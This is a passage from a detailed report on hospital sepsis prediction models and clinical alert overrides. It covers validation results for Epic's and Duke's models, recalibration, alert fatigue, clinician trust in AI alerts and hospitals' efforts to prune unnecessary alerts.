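Epic also cited the study by Wong and colleagues as independent validation of the newer model. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, were earlier critics of Epic who had worked on the 2021 Michigan study. The study by Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters and found that the newer model beat the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The newer model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

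The table shows how much the four systems still differed. Each threshold is the score that would catch 60% of that system's sepsis cases. The sepsis rates exclude the cases in the last column.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, one referral hospital | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
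| Oregon Health & Science University, one referral hospital | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, six academic and community hospitals | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, one hospital serving many poorer patients | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The model ranked patients by sepsis risk most accurately at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The two referral hospitals also had sicker patients, which fits the pattern among the nine hospitals.

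The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count had made the model's scores reliable. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 therefore excludes nearly a third of its sepsis patients.

The model's accuracy also varies with patients' age. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with under 1% of patients younger than 34. With the same software and threshold, a hospital in a retirement town could have several times as many false alarms as one near a university.

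The alert load was high everywhere. When Wong and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis began within 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Muting repeat alerts reduces the number of alerts without making the rest more accurate, and it can do harm. At Tufts, muting the model for eight hours after each alert lowered its AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

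All four systems had fitted the newer model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without this step. Tufts used the standard version and still got an AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays, in the middle of the range for the four fitted versions. The newer model's better results may therefore owe more to Epic's new design than to local data. Tuttle and colleagues expect that fitting would have helped at Tufts, but testing this would require running both versions on the same patients, which neither study did.

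The researchers' definition of sepsis may also make a model already in use look more accurate than it is. The definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so a false alarm can look like a correct prediction if it prompts a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old model.

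### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. They trained the newer model on about 250,000 encounters, then ran it silently on 198,494 later ones at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. They judged the same scores against three definitions.

The AUROC of Epic's newer sepsis model varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition the model was trained to predict, which counted 2.9% of encounters as sepsis. It was 0.94 under a version of the definition behind SEP-1, the federal quality measure (1.2% of encounters), and 0.85 under the definition the CDC uses for surveillance (2.0%). This 0.09 range was almost as large as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. A hospital's AUROC may therefore differ from a published one because the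 two used different definitions of sepsis.

A single locally trained model, tested under a single definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), performed about equally well in different types of hospital. Its AUROC was 0.88 in the academic hospitals, 0.90 in the community hospitals and 0.89 in two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds. Performance varied more by department. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues point out that emergency department patients have everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, so they are easier to rank by risk than patients in intensive care, who are all very ill.

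*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found something similar among the departments of a single hospital. The share of clinical variables with a statistically significant association with sepsis was 95% in the emergency department but only 38% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments. Some of this difference may be due to sample size, since departments with fewer patients will produce fewer significant results. But simple scores with fixed rules also lost accuracy in departments where their components were weak predictors of sepsis, while machine-learning models lost less. A hospital that replaces a complex model with a simple one may therefore find that the simple one doesn't transfer more reliably.

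The model at Mass General Brigham still produced many false alarms. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged encounters had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. Even at very high scores, at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

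Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This would be a clear advance on the first model, but it holds only for scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis, so 0.75 may be closer to what the model adds to their own judgement.

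Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model may save lives. In it, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after alerts began, and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital afterward. They identified patients by billing codes. As with New York's sepsis rule, an increase in milder recorded cases could explain part of the fall.

### Why Sepsis Watch did well in Ohio

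Sepsis Watch, which Duke built for itself, is the best evidence that a sepsis model can work well in another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency departments, two of them not attached to a hospital. Duke had trained the model on its own patients from 2014 and 2015, while the Ohio encounters took place in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

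The thresholds also transferred well. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows that at a threshold of 0.6 the model caught between 82% and 91% of cases in each of the four departments. By contrast, no single threshold for Epic's newer model worked similarly in all four health systems. However, the four Ohio departments belong to one health system, so their results count as only one successful transfer to a new organisation.

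The test was also easier than the ones Epic's model faced in most studies. It covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Most stays were short, with a median of about two and a half hours in the two departments not attached to a hospital, so many patients were fairly well and the model could rank them as low risk. The researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour.

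The definition of sepsis that Valan and colleagues used probably helped as well. It required at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast pulse), an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage. The model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, which can often show that a patient already meets most of the definition. Epic's newer model had its highest AUROC at Mass General Brigham, 0.94, under the SEP-1 definition, which uses the same signs of inflammation. The Ohio figures therefore don't prove that Duke's model is better than Epic's, and the study did not compare the two.

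Still, Duke and Summa used the same definition, and measurements such as temperature and blood pressure mean much the same in North Carolina as in Ohio. A similar reason probably explains why the ventilator protocols from LDS Hospital transferred well. Most of the researchers worked for Duke or a company called Cohere Med, and they used past records, so an independent test on live data would be useful.

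*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a model trained on a public set of US intensive care records and then applied, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions at a university hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. All the patients were in intensive care, where sepsis is hardest to pick out. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers defined infection by at least three days of antibiotics. The model used the absence of a measurement as a clue, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have taught it the US hospital's testing habits. The AUROC also depended on the scoring method, falling to 0.61 when they judged a single prediction made six hours before onset.

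### What an alert means where sepsis is rarer

The Ohio results also show that a model can rank patients very well and still produce mostly false alarms. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest positive predictive value, and only about 1% of its patients had sepsis. With each threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 16% of alerts there were correct, compared with 24% at the busiest department.

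Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two hospitals that each see 1,000 patients and differ only in their sepsis rate.

| | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 56 | 16 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| All alerts | 149 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 14% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all patients in both hospitals are free of sepsis, but the second hospital has fewer true cases to find. For 38% of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 97%.

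In real hospitals, the model often performs better than this. Where sepsis is rare, the other patients tend to be less ill, so the model is less likely to flag them wrongly. At the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its alerts was correct. A committee can't predict the number of alerts from its hospital's sepsis rate alone, so a silent trial is a better guide.

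### Recalibration

A change in the sepsis rate also upsets calibration. If a model gives accurate risks where 7% of patients have sepsis, it will overestimate them where only 2% do. Recalibration corrects this without retraining the model. The simplest kind shifts every patient's risk by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The calculation has three steps:

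1. Find the shift. The log-odds of 7% are ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.587, and those of 2% are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.892. The difference is 1.305.
2. Subtract it from the patient's log-odds. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.386. Subtracting 1.305 gives −2.691.
3. Convert the result back to a risk. Log-odds of −2.691 correspond to odds of 0.068, or a risk of about 6%.

This has the same effect as dividing everyone's odds by about 3.7. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. If the hospital keeps its alert threshold at a risk of 20%, it will have fewer alerts and miss more cases. Lowering the threshold to 6% would flag the same patients as before.

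The correction assumes that the original risks were accurate and that only the sepsis rate differs. The model's inputs must have the same distribution in both hospitals among patients with sepsis, and also among patients without it. Both hospitals must also define sepsis and record the data in the same way. The studies of Epic's model give good reason to doubt the assumption about patients without sepsis, who are often much sicker in a referral hospital than in a community hospital.

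A small hospital can make this correction but may not know its own sepsis rate precisely. If it finds 20 cases among 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The example patient's corrected risk could be from about 4% to 10%. The hospital could narrow this range by adding more years of records, as long as its patients and its way of recording sepsis had not changed much.

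Epic's score is not a probability, so a hospital would first have to work out from its own records what share of patients at each score went on to develop sepsis. If it only wants to decide when alerts appear, it can skip this step and adjust the threshold.

Sometimes a model's predicted risks are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Analysts can correct this by multiplying the log-odds by a number below one as well as shifting them. To find the right number, they need to know which local patients developed sepsis, not just the overall rate.

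### When a model needs retraining

Neither kind of recalibration changes the order in which a model ranks patients. Recalibration could not have fixed Epic's first model at the hospital where the AUROC was 0.54, because the model's scores barely distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest. If the ranking is still poor after the hospital has checked its data feed and codes, the model needs retraining or replacing.

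Retraining is necessary when the relationship between the inputs and sepsis has changed, for example because the new hospital gives every patient a test that raises the model's risk estimate. The model will then overestimate risk by different amounts for different patients, and no single shift can correct that. A hospital may also have to retrain the model if it wants to predict sepsis under a different definition, since the original model was trained on different cases.

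Valan and colleagues describe a study by Moor and colleagues in which sepsis models had an average AUROC of 0.84 where they were trained and 0.76 elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a small local sample raised the 0.76, but not to 0.84. Anyone who retrains a model also has to account for how the old one influenced care. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a report from Duke, gives this warning about Sepsis Watch.

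According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends fitting its newer model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that pace, one of them would need nearly three years to reach 35,000, and those encounters would include only about 320 cases of sepsis. By then the hospital's patients, staff or laboratory tests might have changed.

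These two hospitals did not have to wait, because they used the version trained on the whole group's records. Its AUROC there was 0.89, based on only 102 cases, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.92 rules out a large drop like those in Berlin and Toronto. An independent 25-bed hospital could try a version trained by a larger neighbour, then use its own patients to check the ranking and set the threshold.

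## What alert overrides reveal about fatigue, trust and judgement

Even an accurate alert helps patients only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. Record systems log overrides, so a hospital can easily count how often its staff dismiss an alert, but finding out why takes more work. Most research on overrides concerns drug alerts, which hospitals have used for much longer than machine-learning risk scores. Clinicians override most drug alerts, and reviewers who read the patients' records often agree with the decision to override.

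### How often clinicians override drug alerts

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across these and several other types of alert, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides to be clinically justified for the patient.

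Other hospitals report very different figures. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of drug interaction alerts. In the largest study, clinicians at ten US sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts. Clinicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The rate was lower on three English cardiology wards, where Bell, Garfield and colleagues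 (2018) watched prescribers override 69% of 199 alerts of all kinds for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*.

Some of this spread comes from how researchers count. Two of the studies that Villa Zapata and colleagues list each cover 24,849 alerts from Massachusetts clinics over 36 months. One reports that clinicians overrode 55% and the other 60%, so the researchers probably applied different rules to the same data. Doctors also sometimes cancel an order when an alert appears and enter it again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts re-entering the same prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looks only at the doctor's first response would record that alert as a success.

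### One hospital with two record systems

Brigham and Women's in Boston, the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one in May 2015. Researchers there reviewed overrides under both systems, including in intensive care. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2017) examined intensive care overrides under the older system. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

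| Type of alert | Whole hospital, home-built system | Intensive care, home-built system | Intensive care, commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 2% | 27% | 88% |

The studies used different samples and criteria, and the 14% comes from only 21 overrides, so most of the differences may mean little. The change in kidney alerts is much larger. Overrides of these alerts became more appropriate largely because the alerts had become less useful. Staff had tailored the old system's kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. In the commercial system, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no alerts. The researchers considered these electrolyte alerts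 clinically insignificant.

The total number of alerts also rose about fivefold. This is some evidence for local adaptation, because the hospital lost its own adjustments when it adopted a vendor's standard content. But even with those adjustments, intensive care clinicians using the old system overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and only 27% of those overrides were appropriate.

### Whether inappropriate overrides harm patients

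The intensive-care study of the commercial system also looked for harm. In six units between July 2016 and April 2017, clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of clinically important alerts and judged 81.6% appropriate. They then searched for adverse drug events, which are injuries from a medicine, in the records of patients who had received the drug.

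There were 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7). The reviewers who looked for harm did not know how their colleagues had classified each override.

The link is probably real, but the figure of six may be too high. In 52 of the 56 events, the drug was only a possible cause. Many events were abnormally long QT intervals, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may cause no symptoms. The criteria for an appropriate override also took account of the patient's QT interval beforehand, so a patient whose interval was already long was more likely to have both an "inappropriate" override and an "event", whatever the new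 drug did.

Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for harm, and three of those took place in intensive care, where patients take many drugs and staff watch them closely. A drug interaction that causes muscle damage after several weeks would rarely show up during such a stay.

### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers normally write criteria for each type of alert before they read any records, using published guidelines and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. They then check each patient's record against them. In the intensive-care study, an override could be appropriate if the patient had already taken the drug at home without a reaction, or was dying and needed it for comfort at a reasonable dose. Two pharmacists judged every case separately, discussed any disagreement and called in a physician if they could not settle it.

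Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Allowing for chance matters here because two reviewers who each picked 80% of overrides at random to call appropriate would still agree 68% of the time. In Poly and colleagues' review, the studies that reported kappa had values from 0.79 to 0.97, which is very good agreement.

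However, reviewers who follow the same written rule will agree even if the rule is too lenient. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons clinicians give for an override, and reviewers often accept it if monitoring is appropriate for the drug. Villa Zapata and colleagues worry about the safety of such overrides. Checking that somebody ordered the blood test and read the result is a much stricter standard than accepting the stated plan. Reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down, so they may miss a good reason that a doctor never recorded.

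Results also depend on which cases researchers choose. Some sample only the alerts that clinicians override most often, or only the clinicians who override most, so their results do not represent all overrides in the hospital.

### Two alerts with the same override rate

Suppose two alerts each appear 100 times, and clinicians override each one 90 times. The first alert is relevant to the patient 5 times and the second 40 times.

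| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, and the clinician follows it | 4 | 10 |
| Relevant, but the clinician overrides it | 1 | 30 |
| Irrelevant, and the clinician overrides it | 89 | 60 |
| Irrelevant, but the clinician follows it | 6 | 0 |
| Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all overrides | 1 of 90 (1%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The override rate is 90% for both alerts, but the hospital has two different problems. Clinicians handle the first alert well but waste time on it, so the committee should make that alert's rule more specific. The second alert is right much more often, and clinicians miss three-quarters of the cases in which it matters, so the committee needs to find out why before it changes anything.

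A framework by Allison McCoy and colleagues, which HealthExec describes in *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, sorts outcomes into successes, justifiable overrides, failures to follow good advice, and unintended harm caused by alerts. A study that reviews only overrides would miss the six cases in which clinicians followed the first alert needlessly. These cases could count as unintended harm, since some patients may have lost a drug they needed.

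A target for the override rate could make care worse. A clinician with perfect judgement would override the first alert 95 times in 100, and could only meet a target below 80% by accepting alerts that should be overridden. The same applies to risk scores. About one in seven of the sepsis alerts at Tufts would have been correct, so a clinician with perfect judgement would dismiss roughly 85% of them. An alert can also help despite a high override rate, as the pneumonia prompts at HCA Healthcare probably did.

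### How to measure alert fatigue

Few people have said how to tell whether alert fatigue is present, though a high override rate is often cited as proof of it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

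Ray and colleagues propose a different measure, which they say still needs testing. A hospital would first establish how often clinicians respond appropriately to an alert. It would then look for a statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline, after allowing for other influences such as a busy winter. This is better than a raw override rate because it accounts for whether the clinician was right.

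The measure can improve when clinicians stop reading alerts. Clinicians respond appropriately to the first alert 93 times in 100, following it 4 times when it is relevant and overriding it 89 times when it is not. If fatigue led them to dismiss it every time without reading it, appropriate responses would rise to 95. For the second alert, the same change would lower appropriate responses from 70 to 60. A hospital should therefore track responses to relevant alerts separately, because the share followed would fall for both alerts, from 4 in 5 to none for the first and from 10 in 40 to none for the second.

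This takes a lot of record review if an alert is rarely relevant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of relevant alerts that clinicians respond to, a hospital would need about 80 relevant alerts from each period. Reviewers would have to read about 1,600 records per period to find that many for an alert like the first, but only 200 for one like the second. The timing of the baseline also matters, because if clinicians were already ignoring the alert when measurement began, the response rate would have little room to fall.

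### Workload and repeated exposure

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians have too much work, or too many alerts, to give each alert proper attention. The other is desensitisation, where they see the same alert so often that they stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using past primary care records.

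Clinicians were more likely to override alerts when several appeared for the same patient. Their overall workload made no measurable difference, and there was no sign that seeing an alert repeatedly made them less likely to respond to it. These results support a narrow form of the overload explanation, in which clinicians override alerts because too many appear at once. If that is right, removing some of the alerts that appear together would help more than spreading patients among more doctors.

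The study could not show cause and effect. Patients who trigger several alerts tend to be more complicated cases, and a doctor may have good reasons to give them unusual combinations of drugs. Other research on the number of alerts has had inconsistent results. Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling (2022), in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 60 articles and found that more frequent alerts were linked to higher acceptance in one study and lower in another. The type of alert affected acceptance in all seven studies that measured it.

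In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors described both overload and desensitisation. Some failed to notice alerts, some recognised an alert by its layout and dismissed it without reading the details, and others found alerts tiring because they took so much effort to interpret. Several said they stopped paying attention to alerts that kept reappearing, and many said fatigue was worse when they were busy.

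Those accounts seem to conflict with Ancker and colleagues' findings, but hospital doctors on a night shift may face pressures that primary care clinicians do not. Doctors can also be wrong about why they ignored an alert. Consistent with the earlier study, Newton and colleagues found that doctors rarely blamed the total number of alerts. The doctors complained about irrelevant and repetitive alerts, and about several appearing at once.

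### What different patterns suggest

A hospital can narrow down the causes of overrides by looking at where and when they occur. The table gives a likely explanation for each pattern and a check that could confirm it.

| Pattern of overrides | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High across all alert types | Alert fatigue, or a system in which most alerts are irrelevant | Review a random sample of each type and see whether clinicians also miss the relevant alerts |
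| High for one type only | A poor rule, or a risk that clinicians underestimate | Judge whether the overrides were appropriate, then ask clinicians how serious they think the risk is |
| High among certain staff | Personal habits, unusual patients or alerts that reach the wrong person | Compare how staff respond to the same alert for similar patients |
| Rising over time | Growing fatigue, or a change in the software or patients | Track responses to relevant alerts from a baseline and compare the dates with software updates |
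| Accompanied by angry comments about one alert | A software fault | Recreate the case in a test record and see whether the alert appears when it should not |

Ray and colleagues explain why the first two patterns differ. If clinicians were too tired of alerts to read them, we would expect them to dismiss all types at similar rates. In one study of outpatients, drug-interaction alerts had the most overrides that were inappropriate, but not the highest override rate. Clinicians may have been reading them and underestimating the danger. If so, a more specific rule might not help and could remove warnings that some patients need. Stating more clearly how serious the interaction is might work better.

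High override rates among certain staff are easy to misread. Cho and colleagues, in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts. These 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, compared with an average of 70% for the other prescribers. Only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate, but the figure was just slightly better among prescribers who overrode fewer alerts, so retraining the 40 would have left most of the problem in place.

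In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) found a different result for drug interactions. They reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Of the 496 overrides, 68% were appropriate. A manager who disciplined these clinicians for their override rates would often have punished good decisions, although the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

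A rise in override rates over time needs the same caution. At Brigham and Women's, override rates for some types of alert rose significantly after the hospital changed its record system. The increase would have looked like fatigue on a monthly chart, but the alerts themselves had changed. Fatigue should usually build gradually, whereas a new rule or a lost setting should cause a jump on a particular date.

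### Override comments as fault reports

Many systems let clinicians choose or write a reason for overriding an alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, studied these reasons at ten US sites and found that many concerned inaccurate alerts. A clinician who gives such a reason may have just seen the software make a mistake, so the hospital should treat it as a possible fault report.

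In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overriding alerts wrote that the patient was not pregnant, that the medication list was out of date, or that the computer had misunderstood the prescription. A committee can check each of these claims. A single comment may turn out to be the clinician's own mistake, but ten similar comments about one rule deserve an investigation, especially if the writers sound exasperated.

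The intensive-care researchers found faults of this kind when they reviewed overrides. When a doctor stopped one blood thinner and started another, the software treated the old drug as still active and warned about the combination. It also warned about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, regardless of whether the dose was high enough for the interaction to be a concern.

Misleading allergy records caused a different problem. Of 99 overrides of paracetamol allergy alerts, only ten were for patients recorded as allergic to paracetamol alone. The rest were for patients recorded as allergic to a product that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and the opioid may have caused the reaction. Clinicians were right to question these alerts, but each override left the record uncorrected for the next doctor. Correcting the record would have helped more than reminding doctors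 to take allergies seriously.

Override comments are incomplete evidence. In the intensive-care study, clinicians gave a reason for only 28% of the interaction alerts they overrode, and two-thirds of those reasons were "will monitor". One junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that nobody had explained how to respond, "so you just choose something that makes sense". Requiring a reason can make clinicians pause over an important alert, as some of the interviewed doctors said, but it can also lead to a meaningless click.

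Wright and colleagues also noticed that clinicians sometimes deferred to another person in their override reasons, although other users often cannot see these entries. A doctor might write that the pharmacist will check the dose, and the pharmacist might never see the note. A hospital that invites comments has to make sure the right people receive them.

### Telling distrust from fatigue

Clinicians may override an alert because they are too fatigued to take it in, because they distrust it even after reading it carefully, or because they trust the system but judge that the alert does not apply to the patient. The log entry is the same in each case, but the appropriate response differs. Fewer interruptions may help the fatigued clinician, and evidence that the alert is accurate may help the distrustful one. The clinician who judged that the alert did not apply may not need any help.

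Fatigue and distrust can reinforce each other. Some of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed had seen so many irrelevant alerts that they became suspicious of alerts in general. But distrust can exist without fatigue. One doctor thought the record system's alerts were so poor that colleagues did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Fewer alerts would not have restored that doctor's trust unless the remaining ones were better.

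Some doctors dismissed alerts because a senior colleague had told them to prescribe the drug and they felt they had no authority to change it. Others assumed that an alert sent to the whole team was someone else's job. Both are problems with who receives the alert, which a hospital can usually change without changing the rule that triggers it.

Surveys about AI have tried to measure trust more directly. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large Romanian hospital. Nurses with more alert fatigue intended more strongly to override AI alerts. The average intention score was 9.4 in the least fatigued third of nurses and 18.9 in the most fatigued third. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it, accounted statistically for about a third of the link between fatigue and intention.

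Clej and colleagues sorted the nurses into three groups, which they called over-trusting (27%), balanced (41%) and resistant (32%). However, they formed these groups from measures of strain and support, such as fatigue, sleep and team climate, and only afterwards compared them with the nurses' answers about trust. High alert fatigue partly defined the "resistant" group, so the study cannot show whether distrust or fatigue matters more. The fatigue questionnaire also asked whether nurses dismissed alerts without fully reading them, which comes close to asking about overrides twice.

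Clinicians surveyed at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta were less willing to trust AI when a patient was seriously ill or undiagnosed. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI, compared with 47% for a patient whose condition was getting worse, 44% for a critically ill patient and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

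Some of this distrust may be good judgement. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's newer sepsis model was much worse at ranking patients by risk in intensive care than in emergency departments. That result supports more caution about AI for critically ill patients than for patients in the emergency department. The Emory survey asked about AI in general, though, and 35 of the 57 respondents had never used it in clinical practice. When the researchers discussed a case of septic shock with five doctors and other prescribers, they were more open to AI for the complicated decisions than for the routine ones, which seems to contradict the survey.

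Neither study recorded what clinicians did when a real alert appeared. Clej and colleagues had no override logs to compare with the nurses' answers. Fewer than one in five of the nurses had received formal training on the hospital's AI tools. Darla and colleagues used mock alerts and imagined cases. People often act differently from how they say they will, particularly when they are busy or a colleague disagrees. At Intermountain, for example, the records did not match what staff said about using the ventilator protocols.

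Newton and colleagues recommend combining system records with clinicians' accounts. Soon after an override, a hospital could ask a few clinicians what the alert was about and why they dismissed it. A reviewer could then check the patient's record. A doctor who cannot remember the alert may be fatigued. If the doctor remembers it and calls it unreliable, the committee can test that claim.

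## What happens when hospitals switch off, retune or enforce alerts

Once a hospital has worked out why clinicians override an alert, it can switch the alert off, retune it to appear for fewer patients, or enforce it by making it hard to dismiss. Each choice involves a trade-off. Suppose clinicians override an alert 90 times in 100, and following it prevents a bad prescription in 4 of the other 10 cases. Switching it off would spare clinicians 96 useless interruptions but let through 4 errors. That might be worthwhile if the errors cause mild nausea, but terrible if they cause bleeding in the brain.

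### Switching alerts off

In a 2008 study, *Turning off frequently overridden drug alerts*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues looked for alerts that a Dutch hospital could safely do without. They identified the drug interaction alerts that staff had overridden most often in one month, then asked 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists whether the hospital could turn each one off for everybody without endangering patients. The interviewees often disagreed, and the researchers concluded that there were few opportunities to do this safely.

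People who wanted to turn off an alert said doctors already knew about the interaction, it was not serious, or staff were monitoring its effects. These reasons can be true on one ward and false on another, but a hospital-wide switch has to suit both. For example, a cardiologist who combines two heart drugs every day will probably remember to check the patient's potassium, but a surgeon who combines them twice a year may need the reminder.

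Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used volunteers to tackle the same problem. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes the hospital's Clickbusters programme, which ran for two rounds of about three months each in 2020. The hospital's Epic record system had 419 alerts, which together appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts shown and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

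Each volunteer chose an alert and studied its rule, its history and how colleagues had responded to it. The volunteer also read override comments and the clinical evidence, then discussed possible changes with the people responsible for that area of care. Staff tested each change before release and monitored it afterwards. Volunteers earned more points for alerts that were complicated or appeared often, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards.

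The 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 as they were, changed 42 and turned off 10. Alerts then appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a fall of about 15%. This estimate accounts for other changes, such as the pandemic's effect on hospital visits.

One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these. Without it, the fall would have been about 6%. The hospital started with only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week, so at least 28,000 of the weekly alerts it removed had never interrupted anyone. Clinicians may have noticed much less relief than the headline figure suggests.

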